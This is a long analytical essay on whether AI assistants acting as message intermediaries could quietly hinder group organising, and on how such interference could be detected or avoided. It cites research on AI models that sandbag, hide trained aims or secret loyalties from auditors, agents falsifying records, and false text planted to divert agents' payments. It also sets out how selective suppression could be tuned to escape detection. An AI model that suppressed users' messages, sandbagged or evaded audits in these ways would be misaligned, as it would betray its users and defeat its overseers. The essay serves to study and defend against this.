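In December 2024, an iPhone feature that summarises notifications showed users a summary of BBC News alerts saying that Luigi Mangione, who had been charged with murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC complained, and after further false alerts, including one that named the winner of a darts championship before the final, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It continued to summarise notifications from other apps, including messages.

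These accidents show that a company can give a very large number of people a summary that reverses the meaning of the original, though they don't indicate how often summaries go wrong. The BBC could correct the record because it had published the story and its readers knew what it had said. When an assistant summarizes the tenant's invitation for flat 14, only one person reads the summary, and the tenant doesn't know what it says.

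An intermediary can also deliver a message intact but too late. The best measurement of the effect of delay comes from the simulated market, where agents with several offers accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of business, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering last. All messages passed through one central server, so whoever ran such a server could decide which business an agent chose by holding back the others' replies for a few seconds.

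People wait longer than these agents did, but a deadline has the same effect on them, since an invitation to a Thursday meeting is useless if it arrives on Friday. When households join after seeing others join, each delay also holds up the households that would follow, so the deadline may pass before some of them join, even if every message eventually arrives.

These biases may not last. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top. An opponent who relied on such a bias would have to check after every update that it still worked.

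### Unsuitable times and failed payments

The agents in the simulated market ordered meals and hired contractors, but they didn't have to schedule a meeting for a large group. Suppose an assistant has to find an evening for forty households to meet. On Tuesday 24 are free, including the two that started the campaign, and on Wednesday 27 are free, but those two are away. An assistant that proposes Wednesday can truthfully report that it chose the most popular evening. But the people who were going to speak first will be absent, and perhaps so will others who would have come because of them.

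An assistant can do this deliberately only if it knows who matters, which it may well learn from the messages it writes. It also works only until someone objects. The two keen households will notice that they can't come, and they can ask for another evening.

Payments can fail without anyone intending it. In the simulated market, the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B sometimes stopped before paying and at other times bought far too much, which the researchers attributed to its limited abilities. An assistant that deliberately failed to pay a deposit could look just as incompetent, at least the first time or two.

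Someone outside the assistant's company can also divert a payment. Bansal and colleagues let businesses put false text in their descriptions, such as claims that health inspectors had closed a competitor and that the FBI was investigating others. Such text often diverted all the payments made by agents based on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation the researchers tried. So a landlord might not need control over a tenant's assistant if it is vulnerable to such text, because a false notice that the hall had closed could be enough.

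### Discouraging the user

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four persuasion experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. In three of them, a participant rated a political proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

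Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points and the AI moved it by almost 13. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply with hardly any delay and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had studied its methods.

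In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence, so the AI could influence what people did with their money as well as what they said.

These effects mostly wore off. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. But even a short-lived effect would be enough to hinder the tenant, who only has to be discouraged until Friday.

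But the AI in these experiments argued openly, for 14 minutes in a typical conversation, with people paid to listen. An assistant that spent that long arguing that tenants' meetings are futile would make its interference obvious. A single discouraging remark would be easier to miss, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure the effect of one. They also tried to persuade people to support a proposal or donate, not to talk them out of something they had already decided to do. They note that in earlier research, the conversations that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to take political action.

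### From one person to a group

Together, these experiments show that software can change what people write, what they think of an unfamiliar subject and what their agents buy. Each measured one person or one agent at a time, usually in a single session, and none tested whether an assistant can stop a group from forming.

The experiments on opinion may understate the danger, because a group can fail even if its members' opinions don't change, as when everyone wants a meeting but the invitations don't arrive. But a group can also recover in ways that a lone participant can't. Nobody in the mock elections could ask a friend what the friend's search results looked like, whereas a tenant who meets another on the stairs can ask whether she is coming to the meeting on Thursday.

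Committed organisers are harder to hinder because they send reminders, telephone the people who haven't replied, put a notice by the lifts and knock on doors. If an assistant lost one message in five at random, the chance of losing three reminders in a row would be less than 1%. But an assistant that blocks messages selectively can recognise the reminders as well as the first invitation, and could stop all three. Repetition helps only if some of the messages go another way, and an organiser who believes that nobody is interested may stop sending them.

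An opponent might succeed by leaving the organisers alone and hindering their undecided neighbours, who won't go looking for an invitation they never received. The experiments fit this idea fairly well. Epstein and Robertson studied undecided voters, and Epstein and Li screened out people with strong opinions. In the experiment on social media, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the subject.

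An assistant can also easily identify hesitant people. A neighbour who asks it "Is it worth going to this meeting?" reveals that he might stay at home, which he may not have told the organisers. An opponent that controlled his assistant could focus its interference on people like him and leave the tenant's own messages untouched.

This would work less well if the organisers could reach hesitant people another way. A neighbour's invitation in person may persuade a tenant more than anything an assistant says, but organisers whose members are spread across thirty buildings may not know a hesitant tenant exists until he answers a message.

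### An experiment with groups

Researchers could test the premise directly by giving groups a joint task and having assistants carry their messages. Suppose twelve strangers each hold part of the information needed to discover that they share a problem. They have a week to find each other, agree on a time and meet online, and everyone receives a bonus if at least eight turn up. Two of them are paid extra to organise, so that each group has someone who will persist.

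The assistants in some groups would pass on every message. In others they would suppress 10%, 20% or 50% of the messages about the meeting and otherwise work normally. The researchers would then compare how many groups reached eight, how many people came to each meeting and how often the organisers tried again. Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, whose code is public, already sends every message through one server. They suggest extending the market so that people can interact with it directly. With some adaptation, it could also suppress a known share of the messages.

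Further groups would test the objection and the reply. Some could also telephone each other, which would show how much a second channel helps. In others, the assistants would suppress the same number of messages, but only messages to people who had said beforehand that they were unsure about taking part. If that did more damage than random losses, it would support the idea that interference only needs to affect hesitant people. Other groups would lose as many messages but know about it, which would separate the harm of losing messages from the harm of not knowing they were lost.

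The experiment would have to be large, because each group counts as one result however many people belong to it. Suppose 60% of groups succeed without interference and 40% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 97 groups in each condition. Four conditions with twelve people per group would take about 4,700 participants, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

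The participants would have to agree in advance to use assistants that might not work properly, which could make them more suspicious than ordinary users. They would also be strangers who risked only a small bonus, while the tenant's neighbours may fear losing their homes. That fear could make the neighbours easier to discourage, but it might also lead them to knock on each other's doors.

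## Detection: whether interference could go unnoticed

The seventh premise of the chokepoint argument is that nobody would notice the interference until it was too late to respond. But people can notice interference and still be unable to act on it. The tenant may suspect that her assistant lost some invitations but be unable to prove it. Or she may prove it to a friend in flat 9 while the rest of the block still believes that nobody cared about the heating.

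### Suspicion, evidence and common knowledge

One person alone can suspect interference, but suspicion is unreliable. If ordinary faults lose one invitation in twenty and the tenant sends forty, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be lost even without interference. If she blames her assistant every time, she will usually be wrong, and her neighbours will soon stop listening to her.

If someone can show that messages on one subject go missing more often than ordinary faults would explain, they have evidence of interference. That evidence can be useful even if few people know about it, because it lets a regulator open an investigation or an honest company find and repair the fault.

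Resisting interference requires common knowledge of it, because people have to change their habits together, and each needs to know that the others know. If a tenant organising a meeting is the only one who knows that AI assistants are losing her invitations, she can telephone people, but she can't count on her neighbours to look for her messages elsewhere. A neighbour who also knows may still stay at home, expecting the others to have missed the invitation.

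### Messages that disappeared on WeChat

The closest precedent for hidden interference with messages is WeChat, Tencent's Chinese messenger, which had 806 million monthly users in 2016. That year Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat was dropping certain messages without telling the sender or the receiver. In its 2013 tests, senders had received a notice blaming local laws and regulations. By June 2016 the notice was gone, and two people could discover that a message was missing only by comparing their chat logs, according to Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016).

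Tencent filtered the messages on its own servers, so the researchers couldn't find a list of banned words by examining the app's code. Instead, they registered four accounts, using two mainland Chinese phone numbers, one Canadian and one American. Because they controlled both ends of every conversation, they could send words from a list of 26,821 that other Chinese apps had blocked and check what arrived.

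To save time, the researchers pasted hundreds of words into one group message. If it failed to arrive, they sent half of the words, then half of those, until they had isolated the cause, which takes about seven rounds for a hundred words. They found 174 words, phrases and combinations that stopped a message in group chats. In two-person chats, they found only the name of the religious movement Falun Gong, in simplified and traditional characters. The lab suggests that group chats were censored more because they reach more people.

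Some WeChat messages disappeared only because they combined certain terms. The researchers wrote one in which a student mentioned a birthday on 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a book about democracy movements. It did not arrive, but its key terms did when the researchers sent them separately. Anyone testing the terms one at a time would have concluded that WeChat allowed them all.

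One of the blocked combinations closely resembled a call to organise. In August 2016 people in the city of Lianyungang protested over rumours that a nuclear plant would be built there. On 17 August the researchers found that WeChat blocked group messages containing the city's name, the name of a nearby place, the words "city-wide strike" and a phrase about carrying it out on the 15th. When they tried again in November, the message went through, so a researcher who first tested it that month would have found no sign of the earlier block.

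This kind of testing detects blocked content only if researchers think to send it while it is still blocked. Citizen Lab found that WeChat blocked "Falun Gong" in private chats in June but not in August. The lab last recorded a warning notice in December 2013, so silent filtering may have gone on for up to two and a half years before the lab documented it.

The filtering was easier to deny because it could be blamed on ordinary faults. When international users found in January 2013 that WeChat was blocking some of their messages, Tencent said that a technical error had briefly switched on the filter for them. Citizen Lab compares the silent filtering to China's national internet filter, whose timeout errors look like routine network problems. The researchers were also confused when some websites that WeChat's browser blocked were occasionally accessible. They suspected that a few servers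 had outdated blocklists but could not prove it.

The filtering continued after the lab published its findings. *We Chat, They Watch* (Knockel, Parsons et al., Citizen Lab, 2020) reported that WeChat still censored accounts with Chinese phone numbers without notice, and often changed what it blocked in response to the news. The lab had also detected surveillance of users, but the company gave no clear explanation when asked about it.

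WeChat is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the premise, since a small team with four accounts caught one of the world's largest messengers dropping messages. But publishing the finding did not stop the filtering. Chinese law requires companies to control what people post, so Tencent could hardly have stopped because of a critical report from Canada. A company that hid interference from its own government as well as its users would have more to fear from such a report.

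### How many comparisons it takes

A simple formula shows how quickly the same method could expose an AI assistant. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a real assistant. Suppose an intermediary suppresses a fraction *h* of the messages it carries about a movement, choosing them at random. If people compare *n* of those messages with what arrived, the chance that they find at least one missing is

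1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If half the messages disappear, one comparison has a 50% chance of revealing the loss, two have a 75% chance, and five have a 97% chance.

The smaller the share of coordination signals an intermediary carries, the larger the fraction of them it has to suppress to hide a given amount. In the simple model of a block with two committed households, hiding a tenth of all participation was enough to reduce turnout from forty households to about fourteen. To hide a tenth of all coordination signals, the intermediary has to suppress a fraction h = 10% / d of those it carries, where *d* is the delegated share.

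| Share of signals that pass through assistants (d) | Fraction the assistants must suppress (h) | Comparisons needed for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 5 |
| 50% | 20% | 14 |
| 90% | 11% | 26 |
| 100% | 10% | 29 |

An intermediary can hide the same amount of interference more easily when people delegate more of their messages. To stop 10% of all messages when people delegate 20% of them, it has to stop half of those it handles, and five neighbours who compare notes will probably find out. When people delegate 90%, it can stop one in nine of the messages it handles and leave most people with no complaint.

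Detection would still take few comparisons. A tenant with forty households in her block could make the 26 needed in an evening. To be much harder to detect, the intermediary would have to hide fewer signals. If it hid only 1% of all signals at a delegated share of 90%, people would need 269 comparisons, but about 34 of the forty households would still take part. In this model, interference heavy enough to stop the movement is also fairly easy to find if people look for it.

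The calculation assumes that people compare the right messages. If only one message in a thousand concerns the movement and the intermediary stops half of those, someone checking messages at random would need about 6,000 comparisons to detect this. The tenant knows which messages matter, but she may ask the wrong people. Everyone who came to the meeting knew about it, so asking them tells her very little. She has to ask the neighbours who did not come, whom she is less likely to know.

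Another assumption is that messages rarely fail by themselves. If they otherwise always arrived, one missing message would prove interference. Suppose 5% fail because of spam filters and wrong addresses, and the tenant wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the assistants stop half of the messages, she needs seven comparisons, up from five. If they stop one in nine, she needs about 80, up from 26. Ordinary failures therefore make light interference much harder to detect, but have little effect on detecting heavy interference.

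The formula also assumes that the AI does not recognise a test, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models can behave differently when being evaluated.

Finally, somebody has to collect the results. If ten groups in different cities each make eight comparisons, together they have the 80 they need, but each group alone will see one or two failures and probably blame the post or the weather. Citizen Lab did this work for WeChat. To hinder a movement for months, an AI would have to interfere with meeting after meeting, which would give researchers more evidence each week. If it had to stop only one meeting, it might finish before anyone had made enough comparisons.

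### Missing search results and softened drafts

A lost message is the easiest kind of interference to prove because the sender still has the original. If a tenant's message to a neighbour goes missing, the tenant can show her the original and she can show that she never received it. Omissions from search results are harder to prove because there is no original to compare them with. When an assistant lists six neighbours with cold radiators, nobody has a complete list that would show whether it left anyone out.

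A user can sometimes check an assistant's answer because she already knows part of it. If the woman in flat 14 has complained about her radiators in a public post, she can ask her own assistant who in the building has the problem and see whether it finds her post. But she would have to suspect interference first, and if the assistant missed her post, it may have just searched for the wrong words.

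The usual way to detect interference is to compare many searches that differ in only one respect. A researcher could plant complaints about cold radiators in some buildings and about slow lifts in others, then count how often the assistant missed each kind. Suppose it misses 10% of ordinary complaints, but someone has tampered with it so that it misses 20% of those about heating. The researcher would need about 200 searches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One tenant couldn't do that at short notice, but a university or a consumer organisation could.

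Softened drafts are even harder to detect. The tenant can read the whole draft, but she cannot compare it with the stronger letter she would have written herself, and she may like the calmer one better. Ordinary assistants already make people's writing less angry, so a calm letter about the heating does not prove interference. A researcher would have to show that the assistant softened letters to this landlord more than letters to others, and two readers may disagree about whether a sentence is softer.

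Researchers sometimes have something like an original to compare against, as Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara did with DeepSeek's written reasoning. Similarly, a tenant who writes her invitation before showing it to an assistant can see any change to her demand. This doesn't help her neighbour, whose assistant may reduce the invitation to a line about heating repairs, unless the two of them compare the invitation with the summary.

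### Audits for hidden aims

People can also look for the cause of interference by auditing a model, which means examining it for aims that its developers did not intend, if possible before anyone uses it. To learn how well audits work, researchers play auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another team, which doesn't know the aim, tries to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this. The team without access to the model's internals did not. The tenant, a newspaper or a rival company would normally be in that team's position, because only the developer can examine the parameters and training data of a closed model such as ChatGPT.

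AI investigators have since tried the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator found the aim in 13% of its attempts, and that combining the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. Success depended on searching the training data and using tools that interpret a model's internal activity. Anthropic developed the investigators on this game and cautions that they may do worse on others.

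Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. They had trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, relevant to the chokepoint argument, was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared when people discussed specific laws. An AI auditor was allowed ten guesses about each model. The right answer was among them 35.5% of the time when the auditor could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time when it had the best extra tool.

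Results varied widely around the average. An auditor that could only chat recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. In one set of models, it found the scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts, but in 15 of 16 with the best tools. Those tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts, without access to the model's internals, so such access is not always necessary. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

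Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open-weight models to secretly favour a particular politician, but only in conversations with people who already held extreme views that could benefit him. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants. Auditors tried five standard ways of questioning the models from outside. They never exposed the loyalty without knowing which politician to ask about, even when they knew what kind of conversation brought it out. When they did know the politician, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most did much worse.

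They had more success with the training data. An AI that read samples of it could pick out the conversations that taught the loyalty, although it became less precise as those conversations became rarer. This helps a company worried about an insider, but not the public if the company planted the loyalty itself, since the company also holds the data. The questioning produced only thirty answers for each method and model, so a longer investigation might have found more.

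Auditors can also accuse honest models. Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a game in which auditors tried to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. An assistant that botched a room booking on purpose would be sandbagging on a small scale. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and suspecting all three innocent models. When they could also retrain the models, they got two right, which was still worse than guessing. The AI Security Institute reported "very little success" with methods that only examined what the models wrote.

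Retraining on a single correct worked example from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. A company could therefore remove such a fault without knowing whether it was there, as long as it knew which task to retrain. But it might consider arithmetic or programming long before it considered help with tenants' meetings.

Audits work much better against a model that isn't concealing its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to conceal it. A human auditor working with an AI agent had two hours to examine these and two harmless versions, and identified all five correctly.

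Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, expect the same pattern in deliberate tampering. They think standard tests can find a general political bias relatively easily, but that it is much harder to detect a loyalty that a model makes its own plans to serve. They also think current models are not yet capable enough to scheme for someone in this way. If they are right, anyone who wanted to turn a current assistant against a movement would have to use a cruder method, which auditors would be more likely to find.

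But even a perfect audit of the model would miss standing instructions the company gave it later, because those don't change its parameters. An auditor would have to examine the running service repeatedly, with records of what the company had changed.

### When the evidence passes through the same assistants

The regress objection to relying on detection is that checking for interference, and spreading news of it, may pass through the same intermediaries that people are trying to check. Suppose the tenant suspects something and asks her assistant whether the invitations arrived, and it replies that they did. She writes a warning to her neighbours, and their assistants put it with the spam. A local journalist hears about it and asks an assistant whether the story is worth pursuing.

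In a test by Treutlein and colleagues, an AI agent's overall report missed two of three saboteurs, although no AI had tried to protect them. The agent had produced about 2,100 test conversations and summarised them. Its summaries of single conversations nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but when it wrote the overall report, the evidence about those two got lost among many lesser faults. The human auditor found them by reading the most worrying conversations himself.

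People have several sources of evidence that don't depend on asking the assistant. For example, employees can leak, though perhaps none of them would know about interference by a lone insider or a misaligned model.

Logs would help even then, if they recorded the right things. A company's records normally cover what its agents did, so they would miss an invitation that an agent never drafted. A receipt for each neighbour would be more useful, telling the tenant whether the assistant had shown the full invitation, summarised it or held it back. She would then notice that half of them had never seen it. Her neighbours might reasonably object to her knowing what they had read. The receipts would also come from the company she was checking, and agents can falsify records, as some tried to do in the Hugging Face attack, so she would still have to ask a few neighbours whether their receipts were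 accurate.

Rival assistants are a more independent check, and their makers have a commercial reason to help. Google, for example, would gain customers if it could show that ChatGPT lost invitations. But a rival normally sees at most the sender's or the recipient's side of a lost message, so the tenants would have to compare what was sent with what arrived.

In all these checks, the regress ends at the first link that avoids the intermediary, and one such link can be enough. If the tenant meets the woman from flat 14 on the stairs and asks about the invitation, no assistant can change her answer. For the regress to continue, the intermediary would have to cover nearly every path between people who might compare notes.

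Anyone hiding the interference would also have to stop news of it from spreading. Suppose that everyone who hears about it tells five people who haven't heard. If the assistants block a share *d × h* of these warnings, each person reaches 5 × (1 − d × h) others on average, and the news keeps spreading while that number is above one. To stop it, the assistants would have to block more than 80% of the warnings. If only half of all conversations pass through assistants, even blocking everything they carry wouldn't be enough. If 90% do, they would have to block about 89% of what they carry, and two comparisons would then reveal the interference with a probability of nearly 99%.

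So hiding the scandal takes much heavier interference than hindering the meeting did, at a time when people have begun to look for it. The calculation assumes that people believe the warning and pass it on, but many won't, particularly if they have heard false alarms before. If each person tells only two others, blocking half of the warnings is enough to stop the news. The assistants could also just slow it down. With half of the warnings blocked, the news would take four rounds of telling instead of three to reach forty people, and an extra day may be enough for an opponent of Thursday's meeting.

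News that spreads from one person to the next also doesn't create common knowledge. That takes a public event, such as a front page, a court hearing, an admission by the company, or a notice by the lifts if only one building is affected. Grok's odd answers about South Africa were public from the start, but an assistant that loses private invitations leaves no public evidence. Somebody has to compare the invitations sent with those received and publish the results where readers know that others are reading too.

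## Ways round: switching, local models and older channels

Suppose somebody does publish such a comparison, and the tenants learn on Tuesday, two days before they have a meeting to hold, that their assistants have been losing invitations. The fourth premise, that people can't replace their assistants in time, depends partly on the companies that can shut competitors out and partly on how long people take to switch.

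People who want to get round an intermediary have to notice that something is wrong, find another channel and get the rest of their group to switch. Finding a channel may take minutes, since anyone can install another app. Noticing the problem can take far longer. WeChat's silent filter may have run for two and a half years before researchers documented it. Switching is slowest for large, scattered groups, and if only half the members move, the organisers have to keep people informed on both channels.

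### The departures from ChatGPT in 2026

On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that would effectively replace Anthropic's Claude with ChatGPT in classified systems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic had refused the government's terms. The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday's level, according to a Sensor Tower analysis, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

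Claude had ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store in late January. It reached first place that Saturday. On Monday, more Americans downloaded it than ChatGPT for the first time, and ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews.

Use of ChatGPT fell much less than uninstalls rose. Its daily users in the United States fell 2% from the previous week and visits to its website fell 17%, while its daily users worldwide rose 3% on the Monday. Its mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. Few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day, so even four times as many may be a small share of its users.

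Lee's figures end on 3 March, and later figures don't show how many people came back. The departures helped a competitor grow. ChatGPT's market share fell between December and May, but its number of users rose.

The uninstalls also seem to have got the company's attention. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that within days, Altman admitted OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the deal out and said he would amend the contract. He was responding to public criticism as well as lost users, so the uninstalls may not have been the only cause.

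People could leave this quickly because all three steps were easy. OpenAI had announced the deal, so users didn't have to discover it for themselves. Claude was a well-known replacement, and Anthropic had recently added a way to import memories from other assistants. Users could also switch alone, because Claude works equally well whichever assistant their friends use. The departure therefore needed little organising, and anyone who was wavering could see from the App Store's public rankings that many others had left.

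When an assistant loses invitations, its users have no comparable day on which the problem becomes obvious. The episode is good evidence that people will leave over something they know about and dislike, but it is hardly evidence about how long they take to notice a problem, which is the time that hidden interference makes longer.

### Using several assistants at once

Some people already use more than one assistant, which economists call multi-homing, and can switch between them at once. The Indian Express reports that users increasingly move between assistants according to features, integrations and trust, but it doesn't say how many do. Someone who uses two assistants may also notice a fault in one sooner if she happens to ask both the same question, such as who else in her building is cold.

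Using several assistants works better for people who send messages than for people who receive them. The tenant can write her invitation with any of three assistants, or with none, but the neighbour in flat 14 probably lets only one of them sort her mail, so anyone who wants to reach her has to go through that assistant. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck, where a company can face strong competition for users and still be the only route to each user it has. An organiser who uses several assistants therefore gains little unless her neighbours do too.

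People may also be less inclined to use several assistants at once as assistants take on more of their affairs. Asking two chatbots the same question is easy, but two agents that both accept invitations to the same calendar are likely to double-book it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect an assistant that has learned about its user over years to serve her far better than a new one could, which would make leaving it harder than leaving a website. Anthropic's import feature shows that some of this knowledge can be moved, though a list of remembered facts is easier to transfer than a half-finished negotiation with forty neighbours.

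### Running a model at home

A tenant who trusts no company's assistant can run an open-weight model on her own computer. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. But the best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer, so any model she can run at home is further behind than that.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, ran a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on a laptop with a high-end graphics card (Buterin 2026, *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*). It produced 90 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which he considers ideal. The next size up, with 122 billion parameters, did not fit on that laptop. Two machines with much more memory ran it at about 20 tokens a second, and he finds anything below 50 too slow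 to be worth using. For people who can't afford such a laptop, he suggests that a group of friends buy one machine and connect to it remotely.

The smaller model wrote a working flashcard program at the first attempt but failed at a difficult piece of cryptography, which Claude then got right at once. The smaller model also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres instead of 2,768. Buterin concludes that local models are good enough for limited tasks such as transcribing, summarising, translating and checking spelling, but not for serious programming or research. Most of a tenants' association's work consists of these limited tasks, such as summarising forty replies, which a model that trails by a year can still do.

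His set-up also guards against some of the failures an organiser would fear. The model can read his email and Signal messages, but it can send messages only to him unless he sees and confirms the text first. Like any approval step, this covers only the messages the model proposes.

Running a model at home leaves several other intermediaries in place.

- **Search.** Buterin's model looks things up through a program that combines results from ordinary search engines, so those engines still select and rank what it reads. He keeps about a terabyte of downloaded reference material to reduce the number of searches. That won't contain last night's complaint about the radiators.
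- **Other people's assistants.** The tenant's computer can send a perfectly worded invitation to a neighbour whose own assistant files it as spam.
- **The model itself.** Its developer may have trained in a hidden disposition, and Buterin lists this among his worries. Almost all open models come without the data and code that produced them, so users can't check how they came to behave as they do.
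- **Add-ons.** He quotes security researchers who examined instructions that users can download for OpenClaw, a popular agent program. About 15% of those they had seen were malicious.

With a local model, the company can't change instructions overnight, watch the conversation or close the account. If several households share a machine, the person who looks after it also becomes an intermediary, but the others can visit that person.

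### Meetings, telephones and paper

People organised long before they had AI assistants, sometimes within days. On Thursday 1 December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. That night Jo Ann Robinson, a college teacher who led the Women's Political Council, printed tens of thousands of leaflets calling for a bus boycott. Council members and students handed them out on Friday, ministers repeated the call on Sunday, and on Monday most of the city's black passengers stayed off the buses.

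They needed only four days because much of the work was already done. The council had been considering a boycott for months and knew who could hand out leaflets where. A large part of the community already gathered in the churches every Sunday without being invited. A group that starts looking for a printer, a list of names and a meeting place only after its assistants fail will need longer.

| Channel | What the organiser needs | What the others must still do | Where an AI may intervene |
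|---|---|---|---|
| Knocking on doors | Addresses and free evenings | Open the door | Nowhere |
| Notice on paper | A printer and a wall that people pass | Stop and read | Nowhere, unless people photograph it and ask for a summary |
| Telephone | Numbers | Answer | Software that screens calls |
| Direct message | An account on a service that the others use | Read the message themselves | Software that sorts or summarises notifications |

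The first two channels are the most reliable after long disuse. A notice by the lift works even if nobody has put one up for ten years. The telephone depends on people answering calls from unknown numbers, and many have already stopped. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only about a fifth of Americans said they generally answered such calls. Since 2025, iPhones have also been able to ask an unknown caller for a name and a reason before ringing. Encrypted messages have a similar weakness, because encryption protects them in transit but not from an assistant that reads the screen.

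If the tenant rings her 39 neighbours herself, at three minutes a call, she needs about two hours. If one in five doesn't answer, 31 of them hear about the meeting. A telephone tree, in which each person rings two others, spreads the work and can reach everyone in five rounds. But if one call in five goes unanswered, only about 18 neighbours hear, because each missed call also cuts off everyone further down the tree. People who had practised would know whom to ring when somebody didn't answer.

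An obvious blockage can push people back to these channels. On 28 January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all internet access and mobile telephone service. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that this spread the protests, because people who couldn't follow events from home went out to see for themselves and gathered in their own neighbourhoods. Organisers had already called protests for that Friday, so the shutdown was not the only cause. Everybody knew that the network was down, but if an assistant loses a few invitations and otherwise works normally, its users have no similar reason to go outside.

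Groups can keep an older channel usable with little effort. A printed list of telephone numbers and a meeting on the first Monday of every month would give the tenants a focal point that no assistant has to announce. Tenants spread across thirty buildings would find this harder, because they would have to find each other before drawing up the list.

### Agents that answer only to their users

People could also keep using agents but choose ones that no platform controls. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish platform agents, which platform companies control and design to serve their own interests, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. An advocate might run on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud. It could connect people on different messengers in one group chat, so the tenant would not have to persuade anyone to change apps. It could also take over some of the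 effort that stops users from acting together against a platform.

They think such agents need three kinds of support. The first is capable models that don't depend on a platform's permission, since a company can withdraw a model or forbid competing uses in its licence, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules. They propose public investment in models and computing power. The second is regulation that stops platforms from blocking the agents. The third is shared infrastructure, including credentials that identify who is responsible for an agent and clearing houses that monitor transactions for fraud and collusion.

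They consider several objections. Hundreds of millions of people use the platforms' chatbots although alternatives exist, perhaps because they value convenience more than independence. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. A company that starts by building advocates may later find platform agents more profitable, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They reply in part that agents can work across several platforms at once, which can weaken the network effects that defeated earlier alternatives. They also argue that a partial move towards advocates would be better than none.

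The infrastructure Kapoor and colleagues propose could create a new chokepoint. If users tell their agents to deal only with agents that have credentials, whoever issues the credentials can cut off a group such as a tenants' association. Kapoor and colleagues expect clearing houses not to turn into platforms because each would do only one job, but SWIFT also does only one job and is still a chokepoint.

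In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) add a duty of disclosure. They report that platforms often secretly block agents or degrade their access, and they want platforms to publish how they treat agents and agents to declare whom they act for. If a platform complied, people would not have to spend time discovering the interference themselves. A platform intent on hiding interference would presumably break the rule, but anyone who caught it could compare its conduct with its published policy.

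### Whether a personal AI could defend its user

An advocate might have to protect its user from a much more capable AI. Buterin and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about this in July 2025. Kokotajlo and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI wins the trust of its company and the US government and eventually kills nearly everyone. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted Buterin's criticism and answered it point by point.

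Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI immense powers while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He thinks nobody should have to face a superhuman persuader alone, and that each person should have a slightly less capable AI that runs locally, is loyal to them and analyses what they are told. He gives an early and modest example, the Taiwanese app Message Checker, which examines messages on the user's own phone. He admits that getting everyone to use such tools in a few years would be very hard, but suggests it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and programmers did.

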